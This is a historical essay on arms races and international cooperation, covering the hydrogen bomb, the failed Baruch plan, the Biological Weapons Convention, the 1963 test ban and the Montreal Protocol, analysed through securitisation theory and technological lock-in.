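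In January 1950 President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some of the same reactions in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Soviet scientists had been working on the problem since at least 1948, before the committee met, so anyone who assumed in 1949 that the Soviet Union was not pursuing the weapon would have been wrong. The committee's majority had written that it was "by no means certain" the Russians would have the weapon within a decade, and they had it in six years.

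This is the strongest case against treating alarm about a rival as a probable mistake. It doesn't settle whether Truman was right, because the committee's advice did not depend on the Soviets being idle. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. His view has some merit. The Soviet device of 1953 was slightly less powerful than the largest ordinary atomic bomb the Americans had tested the year before, so the United States could have matched the Soviets without a Super for a time, though not by 1955. It might then have been a few years behind, which would have been uncomfortable, but its large stock of atomic bombs would have left it far from defenceless.

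Nobody proposed the pledge to Moscow. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. If so, the unconditional promise would have achieved nothing there. This objection applies less to Fermi and Rabi's version, which relied more on detecting tests than on trust and would have released the United States from its promise after a Soviet test. The United States would then have lost some time, perhaps as much as the roughly three years it needed after Truman's decision.

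### Questions to ask before joining a race

A government that hears it is falling behind could ask five things, most of which cost little to look into.

1. *What have we seen the rival do?* A guess about what we would do in its place does not count. A large programme needs factories, materials and people, and somebody should list the signs that it would leave and go looking for them.
2. *Is this estimate what the rival could do, or what it probably will do?* Both are useful, but a government that plans only against the first will nearly always find itself behind.
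3. *Who gains if the number is high?* The rival may be one of them. In the 1950s the American army and navy had lower estimates of Soviet missiles than the air force, and a president could have made the services argue it out in front of him.
4. *If the rival is racing, how does it help us to race too?* The answer might be that it deters an attack, or that the winner could dictate terms. It might also be that we would merely have the same weapon a little sooner.
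5. *What would we have to learn in order to stop?*

The last question is worth answering before the programme starts, because thousands of people will soon have jobs, reputations and plans that depend on it, and they will be good at thinking of new reasons to continue. A government could write down what the programme is for, who will keep checking on the rival, and how unlikely the threat must become before it reconsiders the programme. It might still decide to continue, as the United States probably would have in 1944 with Japan undefeated. But under such a rule, Roosevelt's advisers would have had to defend a bomb for use against Japan openly, as a new proposal, while there was still time to reject it.

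## National security against the safety of all: atomic energy and biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, yet in 1972 they signed a treaty banning biological weapons. In both cases they were rivals, and their leaders had heard that the weapons could kill on an enormous scale. Fear of falling behind may explain the failure in 1946, but if so, something must have weakened that fear or made it irrelevant by 1972.

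Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, thought the answer had much to do with how leaders described the danger. He defended his dissertation on the subject in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023) and died in a fire the following March.

### Whose survival is at stake

Sears started from *securitisation theory*, which other scholars had developed in the 1990s. According to this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone in authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject. Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an essay that applies Sears's work to AI, uses two imaginary neighbouring countries to show that the number of deaths does not determine which danger counts as a security problem. If one country's coal-fired power station kills ten people a year across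 the border through air pollution, nobody expects the other country to bomb it. If the first country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site seems a realistic response.

*National securitisation* means presenting a danger as a threat to one's own nation from a rival, which justifies exceptional measures against the rival. *Humanity securitisation* means presenting a danger as a threat to all people, which justifies exceptional joint measures. Scholars call this second kind *macrosecuritisation* when it is widely accepted. In 1945 a physicist might have said that atomic bombs endangered civilisation, while a general might have said that Soviet atomic bombs would endanger America. They could have agreed on every fact about the bomb, but the physicist's description supports limits on everybody, while the general's supports building more bombs.

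No world government exists to act for humanity, so Sears argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus. He gave three conditions that affect which description they accept:

1. *The stability of the balance of power.* Leaders who expect their country's position to change quickly have more to fear from a rival.
2. *The domestic groups that frame the threat.* Scientists, armed forces and officials compete to persuade the government, and some have more influence than others.
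3. *Leaders' beliefs.* A president may or may not believe that the danger is real and that the rival would keep a bargain.

Sears studied atomic energy, biological weapons and AI in detail, and also considered other attempts to rally states against a threat to humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten such attempts, four of which succeeded at least partly. Those four concerned biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause).

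This argument could become circular. Sears counts an attempt as a failure if states do not respond adequately to a warning about humanity's survival. If a historian then infers from the poor response that national fears prevailed, no evidence could count against the theory. The three conditions help avoid this because a historian can check them without looking at the result.

### The scientists' proposals for atomic energy

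*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that scientists in many countries knew in advance that an atomic bomb might have tremendous implications for the world. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied project, was already thinking about the period after the war. He expected an arms race unless the United States and Britain told the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and invited Stalin to discuss joint control.

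Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and failed to persuade him. In August he met Franklin Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb, and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project since 1941. When President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, without saying that it was atomic, Stalin already knew more than Truman told him. An earlier and franker conversation would therefore have given away little, though it is much harder to say whether it would have gained anything.

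Politicians understood the danger too. In a memo of 25 April 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks, that the bomb might eventually destroy modern civilisation. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) cite the memo as evidence that those who built the bomb knew it could lead to catastrophe.

In June the physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly, because the basic science was common knowledge and other countries would catch up within a few years. They also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to win the trust needed for any agreement on control. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of other countries watching.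 Four senior scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

After the war, the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, produced a report in March 1946 with much help from Oppenheimer. They did not think inspectors alone could enforce such controls, because the same plants that make fuel for a power station can make material for a bomb. An inspector in a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended.

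Acheson and Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own or control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. National governments could still run safer projects, such as medical research, under licence. Any country caught enriching uranium by itself would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would spread its plants among different countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a monopoly. Other countries would probably have about a year to respond before that government had usable bombs.

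### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch added that countries that broke the agreement must face certain punishment, and that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape that punishment. Acheson thought this would put the Soviet Union off without making the treaty any more effective. If a great power seized the plants, the others might have to go to war to stop it, with or without a vote.

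On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes this line as an early appeal on behalf of all humanity. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants | Countries ban atomic weapons |
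| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once the system of control is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who looks for cheating | The international authority | At first, each government within its own country |
| Punishment | Action by the Security Council, without a veto | Each country's own laws |

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs and trust Stalin not to build any. Nobody found a way to split the bargain into small steps, an approach Robert Jervis later recommended. In July the United States exploded two of its roughly nine bombs in Pacific tests, which is unlikely to have helped. On 30 December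 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

Sears's three conditions fit this result well. The war had destroyed German and Japanese power, and nobody knew how long the American monopoly would last. The scientists were famous but had little political experience, and in February 1946 the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened those who wanted to guard the secret. By August Congress had passed a law barring the government from sharing atomic information even with Britain. As for leaders' beliefs, Matthew Rendall, an international relations scholar at the University of Nottingham, judges that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

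Rendall's remark about Stalin points to a simpler explanation. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin set up a special committee under his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The first Soviet reactor started working on 25 December 1946, days before the UN commission voted. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, neither the wording of the plan nor the arguments between American scientists and generals mattered.

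A weaker version of Sears's account is defensible, in which Stalin's determination was a response to the American monopoly and the secrecy around it. But the Soviet Union had begun its own project during the war, and an honest offer from Roosevelt would not have removed Stalin's reasons for distrusting capitalist countries. International control was probably impossible by 1946 and may never have been possible. If so, the lack of a treaty was not a governance failure by the definition at the start of this history, because no adequate action was available. Neglecting Bohr's suggestion, which was easy to act on, may still have been a smaller failure.

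### How germ weapons became a separate question

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, since talks on both kinds together were making no progress. The Soviet Union objected at first.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. He said that mankind already had too many of "the seeds of its own destruction" in its hands. This was an almost pure case of humanity securitisation, but his government also had reasons that concerned only the United States. Biological weapons acted slowly and might infect the attacker's own troops. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and little need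 for biological weapons, but a poor country might find them an affordable way to threaten a rich one, so a ban would protect the American advantage.

The Soviet Union accepted separate treaties in 1971, and the two governments quickly agreed on a text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. By 2023 it had 186 members, as Lentzos notes in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*.

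### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member who suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union had rejected Baruch's plan for atomic energy, which would have removed the veto, but it signed the 1972 convention, which kept it.

Moscow had long opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. The American government also doubted that inspections would work, and thought it could tolerate some cheating because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Checking is also difficult because members may keep germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so whether a stock is illegal often depends on its purpose. Acheson and Lilienthal had faced the same problem with uranium, and had proposed to solve it by taking all the dangerous work away from national governments.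 Nobody could do that with microbiology, which goes on in hospitals, breweries and universities everywhere.

*The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving intent and the lack of verification that results. It proposes keeping the broad definition, which also covers technologies that nobody had thought of in 1972, and looking for practical signs of trouble. These include the technical risk of the work, who in government oversees it, how careless the laboratory is and how open the country is about it.

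The Soviet Union exploited the weakness. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons alongside military laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention but could not send anyone to look. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the American renunciation, found the Soviet story plausible during the 1980s. He and his colleagues could not visit the city and interview survivors and relatives until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin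 had admitted the military's responsibility. They plotted where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died up to 50 kilometres away along the same line. If inspectors had been able to make such a map in 1979, they could have settled the question in weeks.

The Soviet programme was partly a race, based on the mistaken belief that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed this. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. The lack of verification had allowed the Soviet side to cheat and to go on believing that the Americans were doing the same.

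### Does the theory explain the difference?

In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, Belfield (2023) asks whether the convention belongs among the successes, given the scale of Soviet cheating. The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest in history and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In terms of the four steps from warning to protection, the two governments reached an agreement, but the Soviet Union did not keep to it. The convention still made the American renunciation harder to reverse and gave the rest of the world a clear rule against possessing such weapons, but it did not protect anyone from the most dangerous biological arsenal of the time.

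Part of Sears's theory fits the contrast with 1946. By 1969 both superpowers had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, so the balance between them was more stable and neither had to fear that germ weapons would decide a war. Nixon also met less resistance than Truman would have, because the Army's biological programme was small and secret and had few supporters in Congress.

Missiles fit the theory less well. The Nixon administration renounced germ weapons in 1969 but began deploying multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in 1970, despite warnings from the Senate. The president, the rival and the balance of power were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different decisions. The obvious difference is that American planners wanted MIRVs and had little interest in germ weapons. Sears could reply that few people had presented MIRVs as a threat to all humanity, and that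 the Air Force was a far more powerful advocate than the Army's germ scientists. Both points are fair, but armed forces usually campaign hardest for the weapons they value most.

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Belfield suggests as another example of great-power consensus, may belong in the same group. Neither side gave up much that worked, because neither had a defence that could have stopped a large attack.

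Low military value is also only a partial explanation. American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious germs over very large areas, and the Soviet Union evidently thought such weapons worth having. Nixon's advisers considered germs useless to a country that already had nuclear weapons, but someone with different war plans could disagree. The Soviet Union could still sign the treaty because, without inspectors, it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

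Writing about nuclear disarmament, Lewis-Jones concludes that the survival of humanity and the security of the nation need not conflict, since a nuclear war would destroy the nation as well, but that governments will put humanity first only if they can see that doing so serves their own security. This fits both histories. Nixon could see it about biological weapons, but neither Truman nor Stalin saw it about the atomic bomb, at least not clearly enough to take the first risk. On this view, Sears was right that national fears obstruct agreement, but an appeal to humanity succeeds mainly where the armed forces have little to give up. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting failures than for showing how to avoid them.

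### Why dangerous technologies are hard to remove

The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946. By the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads, most of them American or Soviet. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that often arises as a technology spreads, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, governments could control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive.

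*Technological lock-in* occurs when the interests and institutions built around a technology make it hard to remove. Leaded petrol had refineries and engines built around it, and nuclear weapons have laboratories, military careers and alliances. Walker (2020) lists half a dozen terms that social scientists use for such resistance to change, including entrapment, entrenchment and path dependence.

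Rendall combined this idea with Sears's in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). (A post listed on Rendall's page on an online forum presents the article as his.) He gives two reasons why nuclear weapons came to stay. First, people disagreed in the 1940s about whether the bomb threatened humanity, and by the time they widely recognised the threat, governments had come to depend on the bomb. Second, many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Each generation enjoys the extra years of peace and leaves most of the expected damage to later ones. This is a case of what Jonathan Wiener called the tragedy of the uncommons, the neglect of catastrophes too rare for people to learn from.

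If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, any one president will probably leave office without a war, but the risk is 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over five centuries. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks the yearly risk is nearer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, and concludes that relying on nuclear deterrence for ever must end in disaster.

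The conclusion holds only if the risk does not shrink too fast. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every 20 years, the chance that a nuclear war would ever happen would be only about one in four, though that would still be a terrible risk to accept. Rendall accepts that humanity might solve the problem before a nuclear war happens, but he sees no sign that governments are working on a solution.

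### People who expected a nuclear war and worried about prices

Rendall's survey evidence suggests that ignorance of the danger is not what keeps nuclear weapons in place. In the 1980s, large minorities of Americans thought a nuclear war likely within ten years, and most expected to die if one happened. One researcher combined such answers and found that people in effect gave themselves a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. In three surveys from 2015 to 2018, between 75 and 80 per cent of Russians agreed that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction.

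Except for a few years in the mid-1980s, few Americans named nuclear war as one of the country's most important problems. When researchers asked why, the most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems now. Others said they could do nothing about it. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine and revived talk of nuclear war, Americans still put inflation first by a wide margin.

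Asking people to name the most important problem can keep them from mentioning others, but how people spent their time supports the same conclusion. In a study of students at the University of New Hampshire, 44 per cent put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50 per cent or more. Over half were involved in causes such as human rights or conservation, but only 12 per cent were involved in anything directly related to nuclear war.

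People who believe they can do nothing about a danger have a reason to spend their effort elsewhere, even if they are wrong, so this was not necessarily distraction. Some had also thought about the risk and accepted it. According to a British study from the 1980s, many people considered nuclear war probable in the long run but saw deterrence as the best available way of keeping the peace in the meantime. New economic worries every year gave them and their governments a reason to put the matter off. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds a similar habit among policymakers, who tend to "eternalize" dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

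Rendall expects the same pattern with other technologies, possibly including AI. His clearest example is spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying after decades of continued fossil fuel use, temperatures could rise very quickly. Since an interruption would be unlikely in any one year, each government would be tempted to carry on.

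Lock-in is a matter of degree, however. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, far fewer than at the peak, and South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990. Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme after more than 25 years. It helped that few other institutions depended on the programme, and that the government gave some of the scientists other work by turning part of the programme's main base, Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre. A government that wants to remove a technology might do well to consider early what the people who make it will do next.

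### Weak rules early, fixed rules late

If lock-in grows with time, countries should regulate a dangerous technology as soon as it appears. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) explains why they seldom manage more than declarations and guidelines at that stage. They don't yet know how large the benefits and risks will be, so they can't tell what an agreement would be worth. The few countries able to use the technology also expect most of the benefits, while the rest expect mainly risks, so a strict rule seems to help one group at the expense of the other.

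Both obstacles shrink as the technology spreads and people learn what it does. A strict agreement becomes easier to reach, but at the same time lock-in makes governments less willing to change how they use the technology. They therefore tend to turn existing practice into firmer law without changing it much. Rabitz adds that the weak early rules are part of the problem, because later negotiators build on them instead of starting afresh. He illustrates the argument with nuclear power and synthetic biology.

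The atomic negotiations of 1946 fit the first half of Rabitz's theory, since one country had the bomb and no one knew how soon others would. The Biological Weapons Convention fits less well. In 1925 governments had banned only the use of germ weapons, and in 1972 they also banned possession, a larger change than the theory would lead one to expect. But the Soviet Union continued its germ weapons program in greater secrecy.

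Rabitz's argument weakens the case for accepting a feeble agreement now in the hope of strengthening it later. The convention's members began negotiating an inspection system in the 1990s, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own defensive research. In 2022 the members set up another working group on strengthening the treaty, but Lentzos reports that it can act only by consensus. An early agreement might avoid some of these problems if it set a date for renegotiation or included a rule that automatically became stricter when certain evidence appeared.

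### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted governments to treat the survival of humanity as a matter of security. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that this could lead to rule by "a global security elite" in the name of everyone else. Security has historically meant that a state suspends ordinary politics in an emergency, and that someone in charge decides what counts as one. To protect humanity, someone would have to decide what humanity needs, and it would probably be the countries and experts who already have the most power. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies, and note that powerful states have often justified violence as a defence of civilisation.

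They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and imminent, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A government can end an emergency declared in response to a threat, but there will always be risks, so emergency powers against them might never end. Sears took some of this seriously. In a conversation that Belfield quotes, he said his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" between communities, which may fear different things.

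Gromyko's objections to the Baruch Plan were partly of this kind. The proposed authority would have acted on behalf of humanity, but the United States and its friends would have had most of the votes, and the Soviet Union could not have vetoed any punishment they ordered. Stalin also wanted a bomb, but that does not make the complaint unreasonable.

*Against Aschenbrenner* points out that governments regulate most technologies through milder methods, such as technical standards, expert reports and ordinary laws, without declaring an emergency. These methods leave more room for disagreement and concentrate less power, but they may be too slow or too weak against a rival who is hiding something. To catch the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s, foreign inspectors would have needed the right to enter laboratories at short notice, in the United States as well as in the Soviet Union,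 and the two governments would have had to agree on who sent the inspectors.

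## When rivals did agree: the 1963 test ban and the 1987 ozone treaty

Rivals have sometimes agreed to act on a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air in 1963, less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, which competing companies sold all over the world. Competition and a crowded agenda are therefore not enough on their own to prevent action.

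### Bomb debris in children's teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash, or fallout, fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the explosion the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

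Fallout also reached people who lived nowhere near a test. It contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. Cows eat it with grass, children drink it in milk, and it settles in their bones and teeth, where it gives off radiation for decades. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them, and eventually gathered about 320,000. Children born in 1963 had around 50 times as much in their teeth as those born in 1950. The doses were still small, and scientists disagreed about how many people they would harm, but parents could object without following that debate. In the spring of 1962 some 200,000 people in 13 countries marched against nuclear weapons.

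### Three inspections or twenty

Both superpowers suspended testing in 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. Each could verify most of the ban without the other's help, because an explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country. The Americans had detected the first Soviet bomb that way. But a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to ADST (2016), a set of American diplomats' recollections, Western governments also thought that a ban without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent for later treaties.

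In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, while the United States suggested 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961 and withdrew the offer in November, saying that the West wanted to send spies. Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept only two or three. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed.

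The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose seismographs pick up 100 suspicious tremors in a year, and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three sites at random have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test. With seven visits, the chance rises to 53 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. Even so, a government would have needed far more than seven visits to be nearly certain of finding a test, though it might have settled for three if it only wanted to make cheating risky.

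The negotiators never solved the problem of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to leave underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text by 25 July.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on a treaty. They exchanged private letters about a test ban afterwards, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But the terms were not new, since Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy had offered one in 1961 and again in 1962. So the crisis can explain, at most, why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had refused before.

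Khrushchev had other reasons to agree. Both countries had just finished enormous series of tests, so they gave up less than they would have two years earlier. He had also quarrelled with China, which was close to having a bomb. A ban on open-air tests would hinder a beginner more than it would hinder two countries that already knew how to test underground. China denounced the treaty as a fraud and exploded its first bomb the following year.

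### What the treaty stopped, and what it didn't

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests if no radioactive debris leaves the country, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. France and China did not sign; France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. But the three nuclear powers that signed had caused most of the fallout, and strontium-90 levels in milk soon began to drop.

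The treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and such testing increased, as EBSCO notes. The world had about 33,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 55,000 by 1980. The Soviet Union accounted for the growth, but over the same period the United States adopted MIRVs, which multiplied the number of warheads on its long-range missiles.

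The share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1964. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) gives several explanations. The treaty made the danger seem smaller, and tests felt less immediate once nobody could see them or measure their fallout in milk. Hopes for nuclear power improved the atom's image. Deterrence theory was reassuring, and too complicated for most people to argue with. And from the mid-1960s the Vietnam War took up the energy of the people most likely to protest. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many campaigners were exhausted after ten years.

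The Vietnam War plausibly crowded out concern about nuclear weapons, but it can't explain the whole decline, because much of the fall in the polls came before American combat troops arrived in 1965. In Downs's cycle, people lose interest once they see what a solution would require, but here they seem to have lost interest partly because they thought they already had a solution. Since further treaties followed, Boyer considered whether people were right to relax, but the growth of the arsenals persuaded him that they were not.

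Governments curbed the fallout that had given the campaign much of its force. The 1963 treaty was therefore a success if judged by the warning about strontium-90, which governments heeded, but not if judged by the Franck Report's warning of an arms race, which was as true as ever.

### A warning from a laboratory

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about CFCs. These gases were popular because they are stable and don't burn or poison people. But for the same reason, nothing destroys them in the lower atmosphere. They drift up for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which attacks ozone in two steps:

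1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed any ozone loss that could be blamed on CFCs.

The industry disputed the theory. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Ethyl had made almost the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier, when DuPont was its supplier.

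In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. This was easy because pumps, roll-on deodorants and other propellants were available and often cheaper, and many customers had already switched. The European Community only capped its production capacity, at a level well above its factories' output, and asked for a cut in aerosol use.

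Then progress slowed, partly because the science was uncertain. The National Academies estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 had lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent as knowledge of the chemistry changed. President Ronald Reagan's first appointees at the EPA were reluctant to make new rules, and DuPont stopped looking for substitutes. The spray-can ban may also have led people to think the problem was solved, much as the test ban had. CFC use in refrigerators, foam and electronics factories kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

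### The hole that the negotiators set aside

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted such a loss. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them.

The hole alone does not explain the treaty, which followed in September 1987. Governments had been negotiating since 1982, and two months before Farman's paper appeared they had signed a general agreement on protecting the ozone layer, without any limits on CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet explain it. Aircraft measurements did not provide convincing evidence that chlorine was the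 cause until weeks after the signing.

Benedick may have underestimated how much the ozone hole affected people outside the negotiations. Pictures of it put ozone on front pages, and ministers at home had to approve what the delegates agreed. Still, the case presented to governments rested mostly on the older theory. The EPA estimated that, without limits, ozone loss would cause more than 150 million extra skin cancers among Americans then living or born by 2075, and over three million deaths. The United States therefore had good reason to act for the sake of its own citizens alone.

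### Why DuPont wanted a rule

DuPont and the American industry's lobbying group announced in the autumn of 1986 that they would accept international limits on CFCs. They did so partly because the science had become harder to dismiss and partly because of competition. American producers had lost a large part of their home market when the United States banned CFCs in spray cans, while most European rivals kept theirs. Environmentalists had sued the EPA to make it do more, and members of Congress wanted the United States to act alone if other countries would not act. American companies would rather have a treaty that bound everyone than another American law.

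The treaty could also create a market for CFC substitutes. DuPont thought it could have them ready in about five years, but they would cost more, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were cheap. If two companies shared a market of 100 million kilograms of CFCs a year and earned 10p a kilogram, each would make £5 million. A substitute would earn 50p a kilogram, but at the higher price customers would buy only 60 million kilograms.

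- If both companies switch, they earn £15 million each.
- If one switches alone, its customers leave and it earns nothing.
- The other company then has the whole CFC market and can raise its price, perhaps earning more than £15 million.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise between the two companies would not last, but a law binding both would be worth £10 million a year to each. Their customers would pay for that gain. A third company with no substitute would lose its business, so producers can disagree about the same rule.

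At the start of March 1988, DuPont was still refusing to give up CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel found that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would phase them out completely. It therefore kept its 1975 promise, but only after thirteen years and once it had other products to sell. The dates alone don't establish how much the scientific findings and the other products each influenced the decision.

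### Rules that could tighten

The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the end of the century. These cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up, because CFCs last for decades. Three other provisions did more in the long run.

Members of the ozone treaty could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and later rules also restricted exports of CFCs and trade in products containing them. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would lose more customers as more countries joined.

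Members of the 1987 ozone treaty can vote to speed up the cuts for a chemical it already controls. This "adjustment" needs a two-thirds majority that accounts for enough of the world's consumption. It then binds every member, and parliaments don't have to ratify it. In 1990 members decided to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 a fund was set up to help them pay. India and China joined after that.

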